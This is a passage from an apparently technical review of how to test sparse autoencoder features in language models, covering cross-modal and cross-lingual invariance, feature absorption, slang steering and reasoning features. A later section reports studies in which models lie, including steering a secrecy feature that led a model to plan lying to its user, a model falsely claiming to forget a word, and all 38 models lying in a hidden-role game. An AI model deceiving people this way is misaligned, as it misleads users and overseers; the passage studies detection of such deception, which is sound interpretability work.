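The group-sparse penalty improved labelling most but had the worst reconstruction. The Iso-Energy penalty didn't help here, perhaps because this test used Top-k autoencoders rather than matching pursuit. Matching features afterwards doesn't change the reconstruction, but it needs paired data and assigns a partner to nearly every feature, including those with no real counterpart. Researchers should therefore report each pair's correlation and cosine, and discard weak pairs.

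Other remedies change the autoencoder's structure. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* groups neighbouring image patches that attend to similar things, and encourages each feature to be active across a whole group and inactive in the others. In the language model Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the share of features with matching image and text descriptions rose by 4.3% in an early layer. The gain is modest, but the training did not force the match, since it never compared images with text. *SAVERA* (2026) combines a shared encoder with separate decoders, so a feature can have a different direction in each modality. In principle, this avoids the 21% loss in the baseball example, though the method also adds alignment penalties.

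### Is a forced match evidence about the model?

By itself, a forced match is weak evidence. For a single concept whose two directions have cosine $\rho$, Lee and colleagues prove that an Iso-Energy penalty with weight $\lambda$ merges the two features once

$$\lambda > \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}.$$

The threshold for baseball is 0.53. For the same model, the dictionary has two baseball features at a weight of 0.5 and one at 0.6.

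The formula also shows when a match is informative. Solving it for the cosine gives $\rho > (2-\lambda)/(2+\lambda)$. At a weight of 0.1, features merge only if the cosine is above 0.90, so a merger is good evidence that the directions are close. At a weight of 1, the cosine only has to be above 0.33. These values apply only to the simplified autoencoder, and real training scales the penalty differently, but a match under a light penalty should always be more informative than one under a heavy penalty.

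Dhimoïla and colleagues found some evidence that a light penalty doesn't create false shared features. On artificial data in which the directions differed between modalities, the penalty didn't change how well the autoencoder recovered the true concepts. In CLIP, the ratio of image-caption alignment from shared features to alignment from single-modality features was 0.33 without the penalty and 4.2 with it, while the explained variance fell only from 86% to 84%. In five other models the ratio rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9. Two dictionaries can therefore reconstruct a model's activations about equally well but lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model shares concepts.

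Removing the single-modality features hardly affected how well those five models matched images with captions, which is the best evidence for the shared version. In CLIP, removing them still lowered recall by 0.125.

Kaushik and colleagues prove that if image and caption embeddings are positively aligned and a split dictionary can reconstruct them, a dictionary with shared features can too. But that dictionary contains an extra feature for every image–caption pair, so a shared feature might represent just one photograph and its caption. The existence of such a dictionary follows from the alignment of the embeddings, so it adds no evidence of shared concepts.

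A simple control would be to shuffle the captions and retrain with the same penalty. If just as many shared features appear, the penalty created them. Features that pass this control should also respond to new photographs and texts that were never paired in training.

### The same problem between languages

A model may also represent a concept along a slightly different direction in each language, so a dictionary could need six features to cover one concept in six languages. Overlap scores therefore depend on the dictionary's width. Suppose the directions for "volcano" in Spanish and Portuguese have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and each has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the Japanese direction. A narrow dictionary might use one feature for all three languages, a wider one might separate Japanese, and a very wide one might separate all three. The measured overlap would fall with each split,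 even though the model is the same.

An autoencoder's training text can also make languages look more alike than they are. An autoencoder trained mostly on English may have no features for what is distinctive about Japanese, and so approximate Japanese activations with features learned from English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) examined LLaMA-Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. At every layer, the 21 languages studied were less distinct from one another in LLaMA-Scope's features than in the raw residual stream. The likely causes are English-heavy training text and the design of the autoencoders.

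The study also trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their training text, which was either all English or divided evenly among the 21 languages. In Gemma 2 9B, steering the output language worked better with the multilingual autoencoders on every measure, while the gains in Llama were smaller. The training text therefore affects what an autoencoder captures about languages, though the study did not compare individual shared features.

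Unbalanced training text can also distort counts of language-specific features. Andrylie and colleagues examined autoencoders trained on text that was 74% English, with the rest in German, French, Spanish and Italian. All five languages had fewer specific features than the other ten in the study. The autoencoders may have represented unfamiliar languages with a few features that fired constantly. But the five languages are also related, so a feature for one may often fire on another and fail the test for specificity.

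The sparsity setting can hide a shared feature in one language, as it can in photographs, because features compete to stay active. If Serbian written in Cyrillic activates more competing features, or activates the shared one slightly less, the shared feature may fall below the cutoff. This could explain some of the failures Karne found in that script. Strict sparsity may also favour a feature for a simple cue over one for the concept that the cue accompanies.

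### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is a known fault of sparse autoencoders that affects invariance even without differences in direction. It occurs when a wider dictionary replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. A dictionary that replaces a volcano feature with separate features for volcanoes in English and in Japanese hides an invariance that the model has.

Splitting can also exaggerate invariance. Suppose the model represents a volcano in Japanese text as a part common to all languages plus a part specific to Japanese. A wide dictionary may give each part its own feature. The common feature will then be constant across languages, even though the model's full representation of volcanoes varies.

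Absorption occurs when a general feature fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific feature already includes its direction. Suppose the model represents Etna as the sum of a volcano direction and an Etna direction. A dictionary that learns the two directions separately needs two active features on a text about Etna. If the Etna feature instead points along the sum, one is enough, which lowers the sparsity penalty. The volcano feature then stays off whenever the text is about Etna. Absorption seems to explain why the feature that fired on "station" and "static" did not fire on "state", which had its own feature.

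If a feature for the Japanese word 火山 absorbs the volcano direction, the general volcano feature stays off in Japanese and seems to fail the test of invariance. Absorption can also help a bad candidate pass. For example, a feature for the word "erupted" would stay off in "A rash erupted on his arm" if a feature for skin conditions had absorbed the word there. It would then pass that negative control and look like a volcano feature. A sentence about a crowd that erupted in laughter might show that it responds to the word rather than to volcanoes.

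### Checks to run

1. Test the claim at several widths. If a shared feature appears only in a narrow dictionary, try it on neighbouring concepts, since it may be a merger like the one between baseball and cricket. If it breaks up in a wide one, measure how similar the directions of the pieces are.

2. Repeat the training with different random starting values, and report how many runs contain the shared feature. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders of 4,096 features on one model and paired up the features of each two runs. The average similarity was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which carried about 99% of the activation. Features for rare things such as yaks were unstable, and many claims of invariance concern things that are just as rare. Agreement between runs also can't reveal a bias that they all share, such as the modality split.

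3. Train on balanced data, and report the reconstruction error separately for each language and modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the ratio of images to texts from 5:1 to 1:5. The number of features for each modality changed, but the most active features stayed largely the same. A shared feature should survive similar changes in the mixture of languages.

4. Compare the result with the raw activations. Average the activations on English texts about volcanoes, subtract the average on matched English texts about other things, and use the difference as a direction. Then measure how far Japanese texts and photographs point along it, after subtracting the average for their own language or modality. If those about volcanoes score clearly higher than their controls, the model shares something that the dictionary may have missed. If they don't, while the dictionary has a shared volcano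 feature, the feature may be a merger. The controls must include the same cues as the volcano texts, such as the word "erupted".

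## Comparing literal, figurative, implied and abstract mentions

A volcano feature should not fire on text about a crowd that "erupted" in laughter, but it should fire on a description of lava that contains neither "erupted" nor "volcano". Such tests can keep the language and modality fixed while changing how the text relates to the concept. Four contrasts are useful, and each can rule out a different explanation.

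| Contrast | Example | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word in two senses | "The volcano erupted" and "The crowd erupted" | The feature responds to the word "erupted" | It responds to other words nearby |
| Concept named or implied | "Etna is a volcano" and "Molten rock poured from the summit" | The feature needs the name | It responds to vocabulary that often accompanies the name |
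| Instance or discussion | A program with a security flaw and an essay about security flaws | The feature responds only to code, or only to prose | It responds to computer security in general |
| Text about an act or the act itself | A story about a liar and a lie told by the model | A feature for talk about lying also detects lying | It responds to the instructions that led to the lie |

A feature passes the two-senses test if it fires on only one of the texts, but it passes the implied-concept and discussion tests if it fires on both. For lies, the right result depends on what the feature is claimed to represent. A feature for the topic of lying should fire on the story, while a feature that detects the model's own lies should fire when the model lies and stay off when the model truthfully retells the story.

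### One name with two definitions

Computer code allows a clean version of the two-senses test, because a program can give any name any meaning. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on the names of functions that add numbers. It fired on `bar` when the program defined `bar` to add, but not when the program defined it to multiply. It also fired when `bar` only called another function that added, but not when that function multiplied.

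The name `bar` has no arithmetical meaning outside the program, so a list of words can't explain this. The model also seems to use the feature. When the researchers set it to five times its maximum on a program that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and described the function as returning a sum.

### Slang in English, Hebrew and Russian

In ordinary language, researchers have to find words that already have two senses. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein used such words in *A Universal Vibe?* (2026, accepted for EMNLP 2026) to test whether a model represents informal language in general or only the slang of each language. Native speakers listed words with both a literal and a slang sense, such as "fire" and "sick" in English and пушка in Russian, which means "gun" or, as slang, something excellent.

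The researchers collected 2,835 examples of 130 English words, 4,527 examples of 18 Hebrew words and 1,259 examples of 15 Russian words, all from text written by people. Some examples already had labels, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the rest as slang or literal. In samples checked by hand, its slang labels were correct for 96% of the English examples and 92% of the Hebrew ones.

They ran the examples through the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read the features on the target word only, using public dictionaries with 131,072 features at layers 9 and 20. For each feature $i$ they took the share of slang tokens on which it fired, $s_i$, and subtracted the share of literal tokens on which it fired, $l_i$:

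$$\Delta_i = s_i - l_i$$

They then listed the 100 features with the highest $\Delta_i$ in each language and compared the lists.

| Features that appear in | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| all three languages' lists | 9 | 10 |
| exactly two lists | 32 | 30 |
| only one list | 209 | 210 |

As a baseline, the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times and rebuilt the lists each time. The shuffled lists for all three languages shared 0.74 features on average and 7 at most. The shared features in the real lists are therefore very unlikely to be a coincidence, but they are a small minority. At both layers, about 84% of the distinct features appeared in only one language's list.

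Even the best shared features miss most slang. One at layer 20 fired on 41% of slang tokens in English, 43% in Russian and 13% in Hebrew, and on no more than 1% of literal tokens in any of the three languages. Over the whole dataset, 97% of the tokens it fired on were slang, but it fired on only 24% of slang tokens. The shared features also point in quite different directions. Their average cosine similarity at layer 20 was 0.15, well above that of random features but still an angle of about 81 degrees.

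Using every word in both senses doesn't fully control for which word is used, because the researchers pooled all the words in a language. Suppose "fire" makes up 15% of the slang tokens but only 5% of the literal ones. A feature that activates on "fire" in both senses would have a $\Delta_i$ of 10 percentage points without distinguishing the senses. "Fire" is a slang word in all three languages, so a multilingual feature for fire could appear on all three lists. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it also removes any link between particular words and slang.

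This can't explain the strongest features. No English word supplied more than 5.7% of the slang examples, so no single word could account for a feature that fires on 41% of slang tokens and 1% of literal ones. It might explain some of the weaker features, whose average $\Delta_i$ is 9 to 11 points. Calculating $\Delta_i$ separately for each word and averaging the results would remove the problem.

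A more basic limitation, which Kialy and colleagues acknowledge, is that when "sick" changes from "ill" to "excellent", its meaning, the topic and the emotional tone change along with the register (level of formality). They therefore describe the features as strongly associated with informal language, not as a representation of informality separate from content.

### Steering formality in six unseen languages

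The steering experiment tests whether the shared features affect what the model writes. The researchers averaged the directions of the ten layer 20 features, scaled the result to length 1, and added it at every generated token with a strength between −150 and 100. The model completed 20 openings, such as "The coffee from that shop tastes", in nine languages, six of which had not been used to find the features. GPT-4o-mini then scored each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal).

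| Language | Used to find the features? | Correlation between strength and formality |
|---|---|---|
| English | yes | −0.51 |
| Hebrew | yes | −0.40 |
| Russian | yes | −0.51 |
| German | no | −0.46 |
| Japanese | no | −0.51 |
| Hindi | no | −0.43 |
| Thai | no | −0.50 |
| Georgian | no | −0.33 |
| Amharic | no | −0.44 |

In the six unseen languages, average formality fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Most of the change was on the informal side. Directions made from ten random features, tested only in English and German, had almost no effect.

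The feature's transfer to six unseen languages is the study's best evidence that it is more than a list of slang words. The completions also used local expressions instead of translated English ones. For an opening about a film, the English completion used "so good" and the Russian one used бомба (literally "bomb").

But these completions are enthusiastic as well as informal, so the direction may combine the two. Random features don't control for that. A better comparison would be features for praise in formal text, such as a review that calls a film "a considerable achievement". If those features also made the text informal, the effect would not be specific to register.

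The scores are least certain for the languages that matter most. People checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings in only four of the nine languages. Agreement was good in English (a correlation of 0.77) and German (0.80) but weaker in Hebrew (0.47) and Russian (0.37). About 10% of completions switched language, mostly to English and more often when the steering was informal, which may explain part of the drop.

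About half of the shared features directly promote informal words, mostly English ones such as "dudes" and "vibes". One feature outside the shared set distinguished slang from literal uses in Hebrew and Russian but not in English, yet it promoted the English words "gonna" and "crazy". The researchers suggest that the shared features may work partly as a hub anchored in English, which fits the evidence that the representation space shared by languages is biased towards English.

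A further test suggests that the count of nine or ten shared features is too low. The researchers took features that ranked in the top 20 for two languages but not for the third, and used them to steer the model's output in the third language. At layer 20 the correlations were between −0.72 and −0.77, stronger than those for the ten shared features. A feature can therefore make output in a language less formal without being among the best detectors of slang in that language.

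### Concepts that the text implies but never names

A text can also imply a concept without naming it. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model completed it with "Austin", and features for Texas were active although the prompt did not name the state. When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead. A direct association between "Dallas" and "Austin" could explain the original answer, but not the new one.

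Their medical example requires more inference. They described to the model a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check for. These are typical signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The model's most likely answers, disturbed vision and protein in the urine, are also signs of it.

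Features that fire most strongly on the word "preeclampsia" were active even though the word was not in the prompt. Features for pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by features for blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, features for other symptoms of preeclampsia also turned off, and the model suggested asking about loss of appetite, a common symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had already represented as alternative diagnoses.

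The new answer is informative because it fits one of those alternatives. But the researchers suppressed a group of features together, including some for the symptoms of preeclampsia and some for any discussion of it, so the experiment doesn't show what the features for the word itself contribute.

It also doesn't show whether the model inferred a diagnosis or associated "gestation", "BP" and "liver enzymes" with an article on preeclampsia. Testing a prompt that keeps this vocabulary but reports normal blood pressure and liver enzymes would help. The feature should weaken considerably if it represents the diagnosis, but hardly change if it responds to the vocabulary.

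### An addition feature in tables and citations

Haiku's addition feature is harder to explain by vocabulary. Lindsey and colleagues found it on the problem 36 + 59, where it fires because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and helps the model produce an answer ending in 5. They then looked at where else it fires and found several kinds of text that never mention addition:

- In a table of astronomical measurements, one observation started at minute 6. Earlier ones had lasted 38 to 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45.
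- In a table of monthly costs, each cost was higher than the last by a nearly constant amount.
- In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives 1995.

The number 1959 isn't in the citation, so the model has to recall roughly when the journal began. The attribution graph includes features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

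The feature might instead simply predict a number ending in 5. To test this, the researchers replaced it with a feature for adding two numbers that both end in 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of two such numbers must. This shows that both features affect the answer as expected. To show that the original feature responds to 6 + 9 in particular, researchers could also test it on citations where the year ends in 5 for another reason, such as volume 37 of a journal whose year before founding ends in 8.

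The researchers found these texts by looking at what activated the feature, so the texts are evidence of how varied its inputs are, not of its sensitivity.

### Implied emotions and the words that accompany them

Research on emotions has tested implied concepts more systematically. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed one direction per emotion, without using an autoencoder. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, and the researchers averaged its activations on those stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

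They tested 12 of these directions on messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In the message for sadness, a user says their dog died that morning and they don't know what to do with its things. The activations generally aligned best with the direction for the intended emotion. The instructions for the original stories had also banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the directions could not depend on those words.

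Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, objects that banning a word doesn't ban related words. A story about grief is likely to contain words such as "funeral" that also appear near "grief" in other texts. To test the effect of vocabulary alone, Barenholtz used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Averaging the vectors of a story's words ignores their order and context.

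The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same ban. The averaged vectors identified the right emotion for 41–51% of new stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. When one story was about a vector's emotion and another was about a different emotion, the vector gave the matching story a higher score 84–88% of the time. Even a direction built only from the vector for the emotion's name did so 75–80% of the time.

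The objection also applies to the preeclampsia prompt, and it suggests averaged word vectors as a useful baseline. If these vectors can separate the texts that imply a concept from the controls, a feature's ability to separate them doesn't show that the feature responds to more than vocabulary.

Barenholtz agrees that averaged word vectors cannot account for the results of another of Sofroniew and colleagues' tests, which changes one number and keeps the wording almost constant. For example, a user says they have taken 1,000 mg or 8,000 mg of the painkiller Tylenol, feel great and would like help getting more. The higher dose is life-threatening. In early layers, the "terrified" direction showed no clear difference between the doses at the number. In later layers, it was clearly more active for the higher dose, although the user sounded equally cheerful in both versions.

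Negation gave a similar result. In early layers, an emotion's direction was about equally active on the emotion word whether the user said they felt the emotion or said they didn't. By late layers, its activity had dropped almost to zero in the negated sentence. A word list would match both sentences, so to show that a feature tracks meaning, a tester should include negated sentences and measure the feature in a late enough layer.

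### Insecure code and discussions of insecurity

Templeton and colleagues found several features in Claude 3 Sonnet that fire both on instances of a concept and on discussions of it. Their main example is a feature for security vulnerabilities, which fires on vulnerable code, prose about vulnerabilities, and images of people getting past security measures. Another feature fires on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, and on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

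The researchers see this as a reason for optimism about safety, because if a dictionary's training text includes discussions of a danger, its features might also detect real instances of it. They call the observation very preliminary, and they don't report how many features behave this way.

The dispute is over whether such a feature represents insecurity or just the topic of computer security. Vulnerable code and an article about vulnerabilities both belong to that topic, so a feature for the topic would fire on both.

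The researchers found the feature by training a simple classifier to tell secure code from vulnerable code, so the feature presumably differed between the two. This favours the narrower concept, but the evidence depends on how well the samples matched, since the vulnerable ones might have contained more of certain commands.

The steering result is more convincing. Without steering, the model wrote a program that reserved enough memory for a piece of text plus one byte for the character that marks its end. With the vulnerability feature set to five times its maximum, the model left out the extra byte, which causes a buffer overflow, and never released the memory. A topic feature would be more likely to add comments about security than to produce such small, specific mistakes.

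Steering with the backdoor feature gave a more ambiguous result. The model wrote a working backdoor, but it also named a variable `socket_backdoor` and added helpful comments. A feature for the topic of backdoors might produce the same output.

Four inputs could largely settle whether the vulnerability feature represents insecurity or the topic of security: a vulnerable program, the same program with the flaw fixed, an essay on vulnerabilities, and an essay on a well-designed password system. An insecurity feature should fire on the vulnerable program and the essay on vulnerabilities. A topic feature should fire on both essays, and about equally on the two programs. The fixed program is the most useful control because it can differ from the vulnerable one by a single character. The tests of the code error feature used a similar control, keeping the misspelling and changing only the setting.

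### Talk about deception and deception by the model

The difference between discussing a behavior and engaging in it matters most when the model itself might engage in it. Claude 3 Sonnet has features for secrecy, manipulation and people who bide their time before betraying someone. Any model trained on novels should be expected to have features for deceit. Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of such features, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

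Steering showed that one of these features can cause deception. With the secrecy feature set to five times its maximum activation, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. But that doesn't show that the feature is active when the model deceives someone without steering.

The study's one example of untruthfulness without steering involves a different feature. The researchers asked the model to forget a word, and it claimed to have done so, which is impossible while the word is still in its input. Just before the answer, a feature for inner conflicts and dilemmas was active, and a search limited to features labelled "deception" would have missed it. When the researchers set this feature to twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and admitted that it could not forget.

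DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested the labelled features directly in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. They gave each model a transcript of the first rounds, told it that it was the secret leader, and had it tell the other players which side it was on. All 38 models they tried lied at least once.

In Gemma 2, features with the automatic labels "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed off in most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy fired reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, and none of these changes stopped the model from lying. Suppressing features for bananas with the same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas.

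These results fit the view that the features detect text about deception and not the act, but the labels might also be wrong. Researchers could test this by running the same features on a story about a lying player, told in the style of the game. If the features fire on the story but not on the model's lie, they respond to mentions of deception but not to the act. If they fire on neither, the labels are wrong. The samples were small, with 2 to 30 trials per model, and a false answer in a game about hidden roles may not activate the same features as a lie to a user.

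DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and compared all the features active when the model made the illegal trade with those active when it refused. The two groups separated clearly. But in the smaller model, the features that differed most were for trading transactions, securities regulation, quantities in tables and code that executes trades. These features seem to reflect the topic of the prompts and responses, so the separation is not strong evidence that they detect dishonesty.

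*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports a few features that were strongly active when the model was instructed to answer truthfully and almost inactive when it was instructed to deceive, or the reverse. Because the instructions differed, the features may have responded to the instruction to lie rather than to lying itself. A stricter test would use a single instruction that leads the model to lie on some runs and not on others.

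Dictionaries seem to retain information about deception, even if no labelled feature isolates it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained classifiers to detect several kinds of lies in Gemma 2 27B, using either raw activations or autoencoder features from one layer. The features worked about as well as the activations, and usually no better. A classifier can combine weak signals from many features, so its success doesn't mean any one of them represents lying.

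A claim that a single feature detects lying by the model needs cases in which the topic and the act come apart:

| What the model does | Text about deception? | Model deceives? | Should the feature fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately summarises a story about a con artist | yes | no | no |
| Tells a customer that a faulty car has no known problems, after reading the repair report | no | yes | yes |
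| Gives a wrong date for a battle because it doesn't know the right one | no | no | no |
| Accurately describes the weather | no | no | no |

The wrong date is an essential control, because without it a feature for false statements would look like a feature for lies. Where researchers read the feature also matters. Sofroniew and colleagues measured emotion directions at the end of a user's message and again just before the model's reply, on prompts where the two emotions should differ. The two readings were barely correlated (0.11), and the later one predicted the tone of the reply much better. A test for lying should read the feature just before and during the false answer, because a reading on the repair report would mainly show how the model represents the car.

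## Trying to break the interpretation with planted words and paraphrases

A researcher who tests a feature on negated sentences or implied diagnoses has to guess which words might be triggering it. A more demanding method is to measure which words activate the feature most, then use them to test its label. The researcher can add these words to text that lacks the concept, or paraphrase text that contains the concept to remove them. The table shows both tests for a feature that supposedly represents backtracking (giving up on one step and trying another), with "wait" as the trigger word.

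| | Contains "wait" | Does not contain "wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone backtracks | "Wait, that key is for the garage. Try the brass one." | "The first key wouldn't turn, so she tried the brass one." |
| Nobody backtracks | "Wait by the gate until the bus comes." | "The bus comes at nine." |

A feature for the word fires in the left column, and a feature for backtracking fires in the top row. Both fire in the top left cell and neither fires in the bottom right. Most ordinary examples fall in those two cells, so only examples from the other two can distinguish the features. Planted words test the bottom left cell, where a backtracking feature should not fire, and paraphrases test the top right, where it should. A feature has to pass both tests, because one that never fires would pass the first and one that always fires would pass the second.

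Planting a word tests the interpretation only if the word isn't the concept's name. Putting "volcano" in a text about a bakery adds a mention of a volcano, so a volcano feature should respond. Planting "erupted" is a fair test because the word can also describe things other than volcanoes.

### How the candidates were selected

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used planted words and paraphrases to test features that seem to represent reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and several earlier studies had labelled features "reasoning features" because they fire more on such text than on other text. By Ma and colleagues' criteria, a genuine reasoning feature fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text, does not fire on other text just because it contains phrases such as "therefore",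 and stays stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but not the logic.

They took reasoning text from two datasets, one of worked solutions to hard maths problems and one of reasoned answers to general questions. The comparison text came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. From each source they sampled 1,000 texts, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation on each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation $s$:

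$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}}{s}$$

The top 100 features became the candidates. In the 14 main configurations (each a combination of a model, a layer and a reasoning dataset), their average $d$ ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, a medium to large difference.

Selecting features this way can't distinguish reasoning from the way people and models write when they reason. The candidates also depended heavily on the dataset. In six layers of Gemma 3 models, the lists from the two datasets shared only 11 to 32 of their 100 features. A feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

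### Planting words in other text

For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the words and short phrases in the reasoning text that activated it most. They planted a few of these in non-reasoning texts of 64 tokens and compared the feature's responses to 500 altered texts and 500 unaltered ones. They tried eight ways of planting the words, such as putting three at the start or scattering them through the text, and classified each feature by its largest response.

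| Rise in activation | Cohen's $d$ | Share of candidates | Range across configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Negligible | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10–55% |

Across the main configurations, the share of candidates that showed at least a small rise ranged from 45% to 90%. Eight more configurations, which used other models or other ways of ranking features, widened the range to 43–96%.

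A small rise in activation is far below the response expected if the text contained reasoning. If activations followed a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.2 would put the average altered text above 58% of the unaltered ones, and a $d$ of 0.8 would put it above 79%. The 44% with a large rise are therefore better evidence that words alone drive the features. Taking the best of eight attempts probably added few false cases, because with 500 texts in each group a $d$ of 0.2 is about three standard errors. But planting words also makes a text disjointed, and a control with unrelated words would show how much of the rise this causes.

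In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the median activation across candidate features was 26 on unaltered text, 69 on text with planted words and 144 on real reasoning text. This suggests that for a typical feature, the planted words explain less than half of the difference between unaltered and reasoning text. They seem to account for nearly all of it in the mean activations, which were 417, 550 and 558, but a few features with very high activations dominate those means.

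### Counterexamples written by a model

Features with a negligible rise may respond to something longer than a phrase. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these features from each configuration and had Gemini 3 Pro try to refute the interpretation that they detect reasoning. Gemini was given the examples that activated each feature most strongly and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote five texts that fit the proposal but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning that had activated the feature.

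A text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted as one if it produced less than a twentieth of that highest activation. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds. Gemini then gave a verdict based on all the results.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations met the criteria, nor did any of the 126 tested in the other configurations. One typical failure was a feature in Gemma 3 4B that fired on first-person accounts full of words like "effectively" and "thoroughly", including one about filtering a colony's water supply. It did not fire on a paraphrased calculation of how many stickers Jane had left, which omitted the words "I need to".

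### Were the criteria too strict?

The search was harsh in one respect, because it looked for failures without measuring how common they are. A feature that responded correctly to 90% of Gemini's texts of each kind would still produce at least three failures of each kind about 79% of the time, given ten rounds and a total of 50 texts of each kind. But the real features failed much faster. Of the 153 cases for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% needed at most two. A feature that was right 90% of the time would fail that quickly in about 0.5% of cases. Gemini could learn from the first round before writing the second, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

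Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. One feature failed partly because it fired on directions for tourists to reach a ruined temple by crossing a jungle and then a river. Ordering steps towards a goal is planning, which many people would count as reasoning. Some paraphrases removed the deliberation as well as changing the wording. In one original, the writer considers which areas of AI research are advancing fastest. The paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing rapidly, so a feature for deliberation should not fire on it.

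A deeper problem is that arithmetic, planning and backtracking may have little in common inside a model, so perhaps no single feature should be expected to cover them all. Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, or mixed with cues in one. Their criteria are too strict for testing whether a feature carries any information about reasoning, but they seem about right for testing a feature labelled "reasoning", since the label implies that the feature will track the reasoning when the wording changes.

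Two other studies used such features to improve models' performance. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) amplified features they had linked to reasoning, which raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. They also found evidence that the features exist only in models trained to reason. The method in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) first selects features that make keywords for a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranks them by how well they control the strategy. Using these features to redirect models from wrong lines of reasoning raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

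Features for cues could produce these gains. A model that writes "wait" is more likely to go back and check its work, so a feature that only promotes the word could still improve the answer. Models trained to reason also use such words more, which could explain why other models lack the features. When Ma and colleagues ran their word test on candidates from Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder, 77% responded at least slightly on the maths dataset and 59% on the general one. Ma and colleagues used their own ranking of candidates, so this isn't a direct test of the features that Galichin and colleagues amplified.

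Ma and colleagues' own steering experiment is largely inconclusive. They added three features to Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, at twice their maximum strength. Accuracy on hard science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. The questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the steering probably damaged the model's output in general.

### Why sparsity favours a constant cue

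Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cues. They suppose that the activation on a piece of reasoning text is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g.$$

Here $v_1$ is a direction present in every reasoning text, such as one for the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between texts, such as phrasing and the order of the steps, and $b$ is its strength. The vector $g$ is random and spreads evenly over $m$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1, so its typical size along any one of them is $1/\sqrt{m}$.

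The ideal dictionary in this model has one feature for each direction, all at right angles, and could reconstruct $h$ perfectly without a sparsity penalty. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, each feature's best strength is the size of $h$ along its direction minus $\lambda/2$, or zero if that size is less than $\lambda/2$. The cue therefore loses $\lambda/2$ only once, while the varied part loses up to $\lambda/2$ along every direction and disappears where it is smaller than $\lambda/2$.

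The theorem limits how much of the varied part's squared length survives on average:

$$\text{share surviving} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, features below 0.25 are set to zero. The last column below comes from an exact formula in the proof.

| Directions $m$ | Typical size along each | $u$ | Upper bound on share surviving | Exact share |
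|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 2 | 5% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 0.083 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A cue of strength 1 keeps a strength of 0.75, or 56% of its squared length, no matter how many directions the varied part covers. A Top-k autoencoder has a similar bias. A second theorem implies that if it keeps five features and the varied part covers 1,000 directions, at most about 9% of the varied part survives.

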